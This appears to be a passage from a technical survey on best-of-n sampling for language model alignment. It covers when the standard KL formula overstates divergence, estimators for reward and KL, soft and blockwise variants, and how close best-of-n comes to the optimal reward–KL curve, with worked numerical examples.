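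### Accounting for the policy that supplies the samples

The formula always gives the KL from the policy that generated the candidates, at the sampling settings used to draw them. The policy at those settings may not be the reference policy on the plot. Stiennon and colleagues drew their candidates at temperature 0.7, so the formula gives the KL from their supervised model at that temperature. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser, includes experiments that apply best-of-n to a policy already tuned by reinforcement learning. In those experiments, the formula leaves out all the drift from the earlier tuning.

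A correction is available if both policies' log-probabilities are. Let s be the policy that supplied the samples and ρ the reference policy on the plot. Then

KL(best-of-n || ρ) = KL(best-of-n || s) + the average of log [s(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] over winning responses.

The formula gives the first term, and we can estimate the second from the winners' log-probabilities under s and ρ. Suppose the winners of best-of-64 average 4 nats higher in log-probability at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 1. Best-of-64 then belongs at about 7.2 nats on a plot that measures KL from the temperature-1 policy.

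### Estimating reward for every n from one pool

Reward still has to be estimated from samples. The obvious way to measure the gold reward of best-of-64 is to draw 64 responses, pick the one with the highest proxy reward, record its gold reward, and repeat. Each repetition uses 64 responses to produce a single gold reward value, which can't be reused to estimate the reward of best-of-32.

*WebGPT* gives a more efficient estimator. For each prompt, the researcher draws N responses, where N is at least the largest n on the plot, then estimates the best-of-n result by averaging it over every subset of n responses. The estimate is unbiased because each subset is a sample of n independent draws.

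Nobody has to enumerate the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Response Sᵢ wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the sum of wᵢ times the gold reward of Sᵢ. Using proxy rewards in the same sum gives the proxy curve.

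Suppose a pool of four responses has proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 in the same order. The pool gives four points on each curve:

| n | Weights on S₁ to S₄ | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.50 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 3.33 | 0.683 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 3.75 | 0.675 | 0.43 |
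| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | 0.600 | 0.64 |

Proxy reward rises throughout, while gold reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls, because the response with the highest proxy reward has only the second-highest gold reward. A real plot would average these estimates over many prompts.

Gao and colleagues used this estimator for both gold and proxy scores because it has less variance than repeatedly sampling n responses from the pool with replacement. Sampling with replacement also makes the estimated proxy reward too low on average, because it can draw the same response twice and leave fewer than n distinct candidates.

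The estimator is least reliable when n is close to the pool size N. The top response in the pool has weight n/N, so with a pool of 1,000, one response per prompt determines a tenth of the estimate at n = 100 and all of it at n = 1,000. A pool several times larger than the largest n, or a large set of prompts, reduces this noise. Neighboring points also share nearly all their data, so the curve can look smooth even when the errors are large. Resampling whole prompts and recomputing the curve each time gives intervals that account for the shared data.

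*WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, as its gold judge. That model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected them to be too optimistic at large enough n, where selection would exploit errors both reward models shared.

### The matching win rate

Under the same assumptions, best-of-n beats a single response from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1) when responses are compared by proxy reward. If we draw n + 1 responses from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as its opponent, each response is equally likely to have the highest reward, and best-of-n wins unless the opponent has it. The density of ranks gives the same answer, because a response of rank u beats a random reference response with probability u, and the average of u under the density n·u^(n−1) is n/(n + 1).

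The win rate is thus 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Ties lower the win rate, even when each counts as half a win. In the two-response example, best-of-2 has a win rate of 62.5%.

Together, the two formulas determine the curve of proxy win rate against KL without any experiment. The curve passes through 67% at 0.19 nats, 80% at 0.64 and 94% at 1.84 for any language model and reward model. It can serve as a benchmark for PPO or DPO, but it doesn't measure how good the selected responses are.

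That evidence has to come from a judge other than the reward model. *WebGPT* reports that people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, far below the 98.5% that the formula n/(n + 1) gives when the reward model is the judge. Errors in the reward model explain some of the gap, but some would remain even with a perfect one, because the formula counts any advantage in reward, however small, as a win, while people comparing two answers of similar quality often disagree.

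## When the best-of-n formula overstates KL

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence (posted January 2024, published at ICML 2025). The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts. The gap between the formula and the true KL can be negligible or several nats, depending mainly on how much probability the reference policy gives to the winning responses.

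### Why the formula is an upper bound

We can place all the responses to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, in order of proxy reward, and give each an interval as wide as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the response at the highest one.

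The formula is exact for the points themselves, but best-of-n returns only a response and discards the point's position within its interval. Discarding information can't increase KL (the data processing inequality, which Mroueh's proof also uses), so the KL between the response distributions is no higher than the formula's value.

Within the winner's interval, the highest of n points tends to fall toward the upper end, while a single random point is equally likely to fall anywhere. The proof shows that the gap is the KL between these two distributions of position, averaged over winning responses. The distributions are almost the same in a narrow interval, so the formula is nearly exact. They can differ a lot in a wide one, and the formula counts that difference as drift even though the response is the same wherever the point falls.

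### The two-response example

Beirami and colleagues use the two-response example, with both responses equally likely, to illustrate the problem. Best-of-n returns the bad response with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its KL is

log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

| n | Probability of the good response | True KL (nats) | KL by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
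| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.668 | 1.204 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 3.175 |

As n increases, the true KL levels off at log 2, the KL of a policy that always gives the good response, while the formula grows without limit. From n = 5 onward, the formula's value exceeds the KL of any policy that favors the good response.

The formula can also make identical policies look different. Suppose PPO trains a network to give the good response with probability 0.9375. This is the same policy as best-of-4, which gives each response the same probability. The network's KL, measured from its log-probabilities, is 0.459 nats, but the formula gives 0.636 nats for best-of-4. On a reward–KL plot, the network will appear to earn the same reward with 28% less KL.

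With only two responses, every policy that favors the good one is a tilted policy for some β, so best-of-4 lies exactly on the curve of highest attainable reward. But the formula places it at 0.636 nats, where the highest attainable reward is 0.990, so best-of-4 appears to fall 0.05 short.

### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap for a prompt x is at most

2n(n − 1) × the sum of ρ(y|x)² over all responses y.

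The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical. It is no larger than δ, the probability of the most likely response, so the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is far below 1. If every response has a probability of at most one in a million, the formula for best-of-16 is off by less than 0.0005 nats.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the bound allows a gap of 200 nats, but the formula gives a KL of only 5.9 nats and the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. When there are many equally likely responses, the gap is about 0.04 nats if n equals the number of responses and 1.3 nats if n is ten times that number.

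Let ε be the probability of the highest-reward response under the reference policy. Best-of-n can never make a response more than 1/ε times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so its KL cannot exceed log(1/ε). The formula has no such limit and keeps growing with n. For large n, the gap between the formula and the true KL approaches log(nε) − 1, which is large when nε is far above 1 and grows without bound. For example, if the top response has a probability of 0.2, the KL of best-of-64 is at most 1.61 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

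A common response makes the formula overstate KL by much less if its reward is low. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are the same refusal, and its other responses are each very rare. Best-of-64 almost never returns the refusal if the reward model ranks it last, so the formula is almost exactly right. If the reward model ranks the refusal first, best-of-64 almost always returns it, and the true KL is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

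For the same reason, KL can level off more than once as n grows. Beirami and colleagues constructed an example with five possible responses. The best has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n usually returns the second-best response, and the KL is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The KL stays close to 1.4 until n is large enough for the best response to appear regularly among the samples, then climbs toward log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

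### Ties and pass/fail rewards

When different responses can earn the same reward, as with a pass/fail check, the relevant probability is that of each reward value rather than of a single response.

This holds if best-of-n breaks ties at random or keeps the first of the tied candidates, which has the same effect because the draws are independent. Best-of-n then preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities among responses with equal rewards. The KL comes entirely from the change in how often each reward occurs, so we can compute it as though each reward value were a single response.

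Mroueh's version of the theorem, which allows different responses to have the same reward, relies on the condition that, given its reward, a response has the same distribution under best-of-n as under the reference policy. The proof also covers infinite sets of responses and gives bounds on other divergences, such as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for the chi-squared divergence.

For a pass/fail reward, let p be the probability that a reference response passes. Best-of-n passes with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and its KL is

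q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

At n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats whatever the pass rate. The true KL is lower and varies widely:

| Reference pass rate | Best-of-16 pass rate | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.69 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 0.11 |

On easy prompts, most responses already pass, so selection can change the policy only a little. On very hard prompts, all 16 candidates usually fail, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. On a benchmark with many easy and many very hard problems, the KL can therefore be much lower than the formula gives. The average pass rate is not enough to compute this KL, so a researcher should estimate the pass rate p and the KL for each prompt, then average the KLs.

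Coarse scores have a similar effect. If a judge awards whole numbers from 1 to 10 and 20% of reference responses to a prompt tie for the highest score, KL cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. The formula exceeds that bound once n reaches 13.

A fixed rule for breaking ties changes the policy. Suppose half of all responses pass and the code returns the shortest passing candidate. The returned responses tend to get shorter as n grows, so KL can rise well above log 2 even after the pass rate is almost 100%. A researcher comparing plots needs to know the tie-breaking rule, since two versions of best-of-64 can have the same pass rate but very different KLs.

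### Estimating KL from the winning responses

When exact ties are rare but some responses are common, Beirami and colleagues propose estimating KL from the reference probability of the winning response. For a winner with reference probability ε, the estimate is

dₙ(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

The expression treats the winner as the response with the highest possible reward. The second term is that response's exact contribution to the KL, and the first term treats every other response as having negligible probability. When nε is tiny, dₙ(ε) nearly equals the usual formula. When nε is large, dₙ(ε) approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always returns the winner.

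To use it, a researcher runs best-of-n on each prompt, computes the winner's probability ε under the reference policy, evaluates dₙ, and averages over prompts. The probability must be computed with the same temperature and truncation settings used to sample the candidates. For long responses, ε may be too small for the computer to represent, but the usual formula is then accurate enough.

In the two-response example, the winner's reference probability is always 0.5. For best-of-4, the estimator gives 0.499 nats, while the true KL is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. At n = 8, the estimator gives 0.672 and the true KL is 0.668.

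Every estimate lies between 0 and the formula's value, so the estimator never places best-of-n further to the right than the formula does. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is also never below the true KL. They did not prove this, but tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests were consistent with it. They did prove that dₙ is an upper bound when ε is the probability of the response with the highest possible reward, but in practice a researcher sees only the best of the responses sampled so far.

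A simpler estimate, the average of log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε} over winning responses, is proven never to fall below the true KL. It is nearly 1 nat too high when every response is rare and n is large, but it is close to the true KL when nε is large, where the usual formula fails. Both the estimate and the usual formula are upper bounds, so the lower of the two is also an upper bound. Plotting the lower value gives a conservative position that does not depend on the conjecture.

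#### Noise in the estimate

The estimator can be noisy because dₙ depends on which response wins. In the five-response example, the best response appears in about 10% of best-of-1,000 runs. The estimate is 5.91 nats in those runs and 1.39 nats in the rest. Its average of 1.82 nats matches the true KL to two decimal places, but its standard deviation is 1.33 nats.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem. At n = 1,000, each estimate lies between 0 and 5.91 nats, so its standard deviation is at most 2.95 nats. With one winner for each of 500 independently chosen prompts, the standard error of the average is at most 0.13 nats. The subset weights from *WebGPT* reduce the standard error further. Replacing the gold reward of each response Sᵢ with dₙ(ρ(Sᵢ|x)) in the *WebGPT* weighted sum gives an estimate of the average of dₙ for every n from a single pool.

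The estimator also needs a correction for ties. If ε is the probability of one particular wording of a correct answer, dₙ will be close to the usual formula and won't account for other wordings that earn the same reward. Replacing ε with the probability of earning the winner's reward fixes this, and that probability can be estimated from the pool.

#### Tests on a language model

Beirami and colleagues tested the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with four hand-picked prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", allowed little variation in the response. For these prompts, the formula was loose even at n of about 20. The estimator was much better and lay very close to a tighter upper bound, which the researchers computed by estimating the top response's probability from 100 samples.

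The reward in this test was the log-likelihood of the response under the reference model, so best-of-n always picked the most likely candidate. Rewarding shorter responses instead gave similar trends. Both rewards tend to favor high-probability responses, for which the formula overstates KL the most. A reward model that prefers unusual or detailed answers could produce a smaller gap on the same prompts. The test also used only four chosen prompts, so it can't establish how large the gap is across a typical evaluation set.

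Based on the tests and the bounds, the formula needs care on tasks with short answers, such as factual questions, classification and multiple choice, because a single response can hold much of the probability. The same can happen with translations of short sentences, simple rewrites and standard refusals. Low temperatures and truncated sampling make this concentration more likely. Long summaries and open-ended advice are safer unless their rewards are coarse.

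One check is to count duplicate responses and tied rewards among the candidates, especially near the top of the ranking. Another is to compute nε for the winners, with ε as the probability of the reward value if there are ties. If nε is usually below 0.1, the formula is probably adequate. If it is often above 1, a plot based on the formula may be misleading.

### What changes on published plots

Correcting the KL of a best-of-n point lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and the point's reward stays the same. Beirami and colleagues therefore describe published best-of-n curves that use the formula, such as those of Gao and colleagues, as conservative. A finding that best-of-n earns more reward than PPO at the same or lower KL would still hold after the correction.

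A finding against best-of-n might not hold if the formula overstates its KL. Suppose a plot places PPO at a reward of 1.0 and a KL of 1.5 nats, and best-of-16 at 0.9 and 1.84 nats. PPO appears to dominate. If the true KL of best-of-16 is only 0.7 nats, neither method dominates, and best-of-16 may be the better choice when drift has to stay low.

Overoptimization complicates the comparison because gold reward can rise and then fall as n increases. In that case, the correction moves the peak to a lower KL. Each point keeps its reward at the same or lower KL, but beyond the peak the corrected curve can lie below the old one because its decline starts sooner. An upper envelope avoids this problem, since a user can always choose the smaller n that produced the peak. A plot based on the formula may also overstate the KL at which gold reward starts to fall.

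The curves are conservative only if their rewards are correct. Measured win rates plotted against the formula's KL give a conservative curve, but taking the win rates from the formula n/(n + 1) is not safe, because ties make that formula too high as well. In the two-response example, best-of-4 has a true win rate of 72% at 0.459 nats, while the curve from the two formulas has a win rate of about 76% at that KL. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this curve is never below the true one, which would make it an optimistic benchmark.

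The guarantee also requires the candidates to come from the plot's reference policy at the same sampling settings. Otherwise, the true KL can be higher than the published value.

Researchers have adopted the correction unevenly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Beirami and colleagues' estimator to place their best-of-n points. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, treats the formula as an inequality in its proofs.

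*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) uses the formula to place best-of-n on the horizontal axis. The study drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 evaluation prompts, which included code and mathematics. For tilted policies, it computed KL exactly on each prompt's pool of responses, treating them as equally likely under the reference policy. A best-of-n policy and a tilted policy with the same output probabilities could therefore have different horizontal coordinates.

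This has little effect on their main result, a scaling law for the amount of preference data. For best-of-n, that result uses the highest gold reward over all tested values of n, which doesn't depend on the KL assigned to each n. The choice of formula matters more for finding the KL at which gold reward peaks.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses from the reference policy, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). It behaves like ordinary best-of-n when β is small and like the reference policy when β is very large. For a fixed β, it approaches the tilted policy as n grows.

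One reason to soften the selection is that the reward model may be wrong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model, with another language model as the gold judge. With a weak reward model, performance declined at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

They also proved a bound on its KL. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL of soft best-of-n is at most

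log{n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β)]}.

This bound correctly approaches zero at very large β, but at very small β it approaches log n, which is looser than the best-of-n formula by (n − 1)/n. The best-of-n formula is also a valid upper bound for soft selection. Soft selection is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each candidate's reward/β and picking the candidate with the highest total. The KL between the winning response with its noise and a single draw with its noise is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and discarding the noise cannot increase it.

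The bound from Aminian and colleagues depends only on n, β and the range of rewards, so it cannot reflect how often the reference policy already produces good responses. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give a bound that does. If λᵢ is the probability of choosing candidate i from a particular pool, they compute

D = the sum of λᵢ log(nλᵢ) over the n candidates.

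The average of D over many pools is an upper bound on the KL. Computing it requires only the candidates' rewards, and it is never looser than the bound based on the reward range.

For a pool of four candidates with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and β = 1, the selection probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, so D is 0.44 nats. The best-of-n formula gives 0.64 nats, and the bound based on the reward range gives 1.25 nats if all rewards lie between 1 and 4. A real estimate would average D over many pools for each prompt.

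D also accounts for ties. With a pass/fail reward and a very small β, D is log(n/k) for a pool of n responses of which k pass, or zero if all fail. For best-of-16 with a 50% pass rate, D averages about 0.73 nats, close to the true KL of 0.69 and far below the formula's 1.84. But if no rewards tie, D approaches log n as β shrinks, so the best-of-n formula is the better bound when selection is nearly hard.

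Phan and colleagues also prove that soft best-of-n never has a higher KL than the tilted policy with the same β, and that the average of D exceeds the tilted policy's KL by less than log 2. Their numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be nearer 0.15 nats. They also provide an estimator whose average, before negative estimates are set to zero, is never above the true KL, so a researcher can bound the KL from above and below.

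They checked the bounds on a set of eight possible responses, small enough to compute the exact KL. They kept the reference policy and the range of rewards fixed and changed which responses earned high rewards. KL was much larger when the high-reward responses were rare. The average of D followed these changes closely, while the bound based on the reward range stayed the same.

### Blockwise best-of-n

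Blockwise best-of-n samples n continuations of B tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. This requires a reward model that can score unfinished text.

Each selection adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n to the KL. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most this amount times the expected number of blocks, where the number of blocks is the response length divided by B, rounded up. For responses of 128 tokens, blocks of 32 and n = 4, the bound is 4 × 0.636, or about 2.5 nats. The formula for ordinary best-of-n gives the same value at about 34 full responses, while the blockwise method generates as many tokens as four full responses.

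The bound is less accurate for short blocks, because samples are much more likely to share a few tokens than a whole response. If the reference policy gives each of four successive tokens a probability of 0.8, that block has a probability of 0.41. When such a block also has the highest score, the bound for n = 4 overstates KL by at least 0.08 nats. Over a response of 50 such blocks, the bound is about 32 nats, which is at least 4 nats too high.

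## How close best-of-n comes to the best possible curve

Best-of-n often comes close to the best curve that any method could achieve. It is almost optimal when the vertical axis is proxy win rate. With proxy reward on that axis, the result depends on how rewards are distributed. Best-of-n reaches a little over 90% of the attainable gain if rewards follow a normal distribution, but much less if a few rare responses score far above the rest.

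### The ceiling and the distance from it

The tilted policies form the best possible curve because each one maximizes average reward minus β × KL. Any other policy with the same KL has the same penalty, so its average reward cannot be higher.

The rewritten form of the objective, β log Z(x) − β × KL(π || tilted), also gives the size of any policy's shortfall:

objective of the tilted policy − objective of π = β × KL(π || tilted).

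When π and the tilted policy have the same KL from the reference policy, their KL penalties cancel and this shortfall is the vertical gap on the plot. Otherwise, it also includes the difference between their KL penalties. For example, the earlier policy that puts probability 0.9 on one of two equally good wordings has a reward of 0.9. The tilted policy at β = 0.455 gives each wording 0.45, so it has the same reward. The first policy's KL from the tilted policy is 0.9 × log 2, or 0.62 nats, so its shortfall is 0.455 × 0.62, or 0.28. Because the rewards are equal, this shortfall comes entirely from the penalty on the first policy's extra 0.62 nats of KL from the reference policy.

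Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use this relationship in the other direction to show that if a policy's KL from the reference policy is no larger than the tilted policy's, and its reward is within ε of the tilted policy's, then its KL from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. A method that reaches the ceiling must therefore have produced the tilted policy. A policy just below the ceiling can differ from the tilted policy, especially when β is small. A reward gap of 0.01 allows a KL of up to 0.01 nats at β = 1 but up to 0.2 nats at β = 0.05.

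### Why the ceiling is concave

Flipping a coin to choose between two policies on the best possible curve gives the average of their rewards and at most the average of their KLs, so the curve never falls below the straight line (chord) between them.

The ceiling is usually well above the chord. In the two-response example, flipping a coin to choose between the reference policy and a policy that always gives the good response yields an average reward of 0.75 at a KL of 0.131 nats. The chord doesn't reach that reward until 0.347 nats, where the ceiling is 0.89.

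The slope of the ceiling at each point equals the β of the tilted policy at that point, because the objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL. β falls as KL increases along the ceiling, so each additional nat adds less reward. If an estimated ceiling gets steeper as KL increases, the estimate must contain an error, usually from sampling noise.

### The ceiling for normally distributed rewards

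Suppose rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting raises the mean by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

highest attainable gain = σ × √(2 × KL).

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof that no policy can do better. For every positive β, the gain is at most β × KL + σ²/(2β), and setting β = σ/√(2 × KL) gives the formula above.

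Mroueh shows that the same upper limit applies to other reward distributions if they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails decay at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. No algorithm can exceed this limit unless the reward has heavier tails. The result helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw proxy reward grow roughly with the square root of KL.

The gain from best-of-n is σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table compares this gain with the ceiling at the same KL. The best-of-n formula gives that KL exactly when rewards are continuous.

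| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | KL from the tilted policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34σ | 2.52σ | 93% | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% | 0.67 |

The gap is larger when measured horizontally, as the difference in KL at equal gain. A tilted policy matches the gain of best-of-16 with a KL of 1.56 nats, so best-of-16 has 18% more KL than necessary.

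Best-of-n falls short of the best possible curve because it uses only the ranking of responses. It reweights a response of rank u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n × exp((n − 1) log u). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) therefore describes best-of-n as a tilt on the logarithm of the rank rather than on the reward itself.

The difference is greatest at the extremes. At 1.84 nats, the tilted policy makes a response three standard deviations above the mean 50 times as likely. Best-of-16 makes it only about 16 times as likely, because best-of-n can never multiply a probability by more than n. A response of median reward keeps 16% of its reference probability under the tilted policy and 0.05% under best-of-16. Best-of-n suppresses ordinary responses more than the tilted policy does and favors exceptional ones less.

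### When the reward distribution matters

Best-of-n lies exactly on the best possible curve for one family of continuous reward distributions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that best-of-n equals a tilted policy if and only if rewards have a maximum and their distance below it is exponentially distributed. If that distance averages s, best-of-n is the tilted policy with β = s/(n − 1). The reward is then a constant plus s × log u, where u is its rank, so tilting on reward is the same as tilting on log rank.

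A language model has discrete outputs, so even this match is only approximate. The same paper considers d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the logarithmic pattern. When n is at least 4, the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy is about n/[8(n − 2)d²]. With n = 10 and d = 100, this is about 0.000016 nats. The paper does not resolve the general discrete case.

Best-of-n does much worse when the exponential distribution is reversed, so that the long tail is on the high side. Suppose rewards exceed a minimum by an exponentially distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Best-of-16 then gains 2.38σ, only 72% of the 3.29σ ceiling at the same KL. The tilted policy that reaches this ceiling gains more because it can concentrate on the rare responses far out in the tail.

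Real rewards may be closer to the favorable case. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the gold rewards for every prompt had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The exponential distribution that puts best-of-n on the ceiling has a skewness of −2. Four prompts and one reward model are too few to show a general pattern, but anyone with a pool of scored responses can check the skewness of the scores before assuming that best-of-n is near the ceiling.

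Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give a small example where best-of-n does badly. Three responses have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At n = 4, the policies are:

| Policy | Low reward | Middle reward | High reward | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0 |
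| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Tilted | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.318 | 0.42 |

Best-of-4 obtains only about two-thirds of the attainable gain. It raises the middle response's probability from 0.20 to 0.50 because that response is usually the top-ranked sample when the best one isn't drawn. This adds KL but little reward. The tilted policy leaves the middle response's probability almost unchanged and shifts more probability to the best response. In this example, best-of-n stays well below the best possible curve until n is about 50, when it returns the best response more than 90% of the time.

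Softening the selection in best-of-n can close the gap to the best possible curve. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that KL(tilted || soft best-of-n) is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n when both policies use the same β. With n = 64, the bound is 0.02 nats at β = 0.5 but 86 nats at β = 0.1. Soft best-of-n can therefore stay close to that curve at moderate β, but it may need far more samples when β is small.

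### Dividing KL among prompts

The best possible curve on a reward–KL plot is usually calculated with a limit on KL averaged over prompts, as in Mroueh's version of the problem. Yang and colleagues instead limit KL separately for each prompt. Best-of-n comes closer to the best possible curve under a per-prompt limit, because its KL is the same for every prompt when the formula for that KL is exact.

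A tilted policy with one β for all prompts has a higher KL on prompts where rewards vary more and selection gains the most. Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats on every prompt and an average gain of 1.77. A tilted policy with the same average KL has a KL of 0.37 nats on the first half and 3.30 on the second, and an average gain of 2.14. Best-of-16 therefore reaches 82% of the highest possible gain at this average KL, compared with 92% when all prompts have the same standard deviation.

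If best-of-n falls well below the ceiling, a researcher can test whether the allocation of KL across prompts is responsible by using a larger n on prompts with more varied rewards. Computing the ceiling with equal KL on every prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the allocation.

### What the theory proves for long responses

Yang and colleagues explain the strong performance of best-of-n by analyzing the limit of very long responses. They simplify by assuming that tokens are independent draws from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For a response of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set n = exp(mδ). They prove that the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows.

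The required n grows exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs e¹⁰ samples, or about 22,000. The theorem also allows the total KL between the two policies to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of tokens, so "asymptotically equivalent" policies need not produce the same responses. In the normal example, the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy similarly rises from 0.11 nats at n = 4 to 0.67 nats at n = 1,000, but falls from 18% to 11% of the KL from the reference policy.

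*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* relaxes the assumption of independent tokens. In its model, each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones (a Markov chain), and the reward is a sum of local terms that each involve neighboring contexts. This covers a penalty for repeating a recent word, but generally not a reward model that judges whether an entire answer is correct. With the same exponential growth in n, the KL per token again approaches zero.

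For short outputs, Yang and colleagues rely on numerical tests with randomly generated reference policies and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These tests may be unusually favorable to best-of-n because the reward is the logarithm of a random probability. If those probabilities come from uniform random numbers, the rewards have exactly the exponential shape that puts best-of-n on the best possible curve.

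Mroueh offers a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −R and R. It compares best-of-n with the tilted policy whose KL is log n, and limits the KL between them to

√(2π/n) × (R/β) × [exp(2R/β) − 1].

The bound's 1/√n factor suggests that the two policies converge as n grows, but β must also shrink. A tilted policy's KL cannot exceed 2R/β, so a KL of log n requires 2R/β to be at least log n. The bound is then at least 2.6 nats at n = 4, and this minimum rises with n, so the bound cannot establish that the two policies are close at practical values of n.

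### Win rate and the three-outcome example

The case for best-of-n is much stronger when the vertical axis is win rate against the reference policy, judged by proxy reward. A response's chance of winning is its rank u, so the problem is the same as before with rank in place of reward. Gui and colleagues show that the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where a larger c gives a higher KL. For continuous rewards, its win rate and KL are

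win rate = [(c − 1)eᶜ + 1] / [c(eᶜ − 1)]

KL = c × win rate − log[(eᶜ − 1)/c].

Neither expression depends on the language model or the reward model. The gap between the optimal policy and best-of-n is always less than one percentage point. It is largest at n = 2, where the optimal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-n wins 66.7%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at n = 16 they differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Both best-of-n and win rate depend only on how responses rank by reward, not on the size of the reward differences.

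Policies with nearly equal win rates and KLs can still behave differently. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with three outcomes whose reference probabilities, from worst to best, are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their win rates against the reference policy are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. (The paper prints the first two as 0.30 and 0.75, but those values would give the reference policy a win rate of 63.5% against itself.)

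At n = 4, best-of-n gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The optimal policy with the same KL of 0.45 nats gives them 0.041, 0.552 and 0.408. Their win rates are 71.7% and 72.4%, so the points would almost overlap on a plot. But the optimal policy returns the worst outcome five times as often, which could matter a lot if that outcome is harmful.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a reward threshold. If a reference response reaches the threshold with probability w, this policy has a KL of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. In the three-outcome example, a threshold that excludes only the worst outcome gives a win rate of 65.0% at 0.36 nats. Best-of-3 has a higher win rate at a lower KL, with 68.3% at 0.32 nats.

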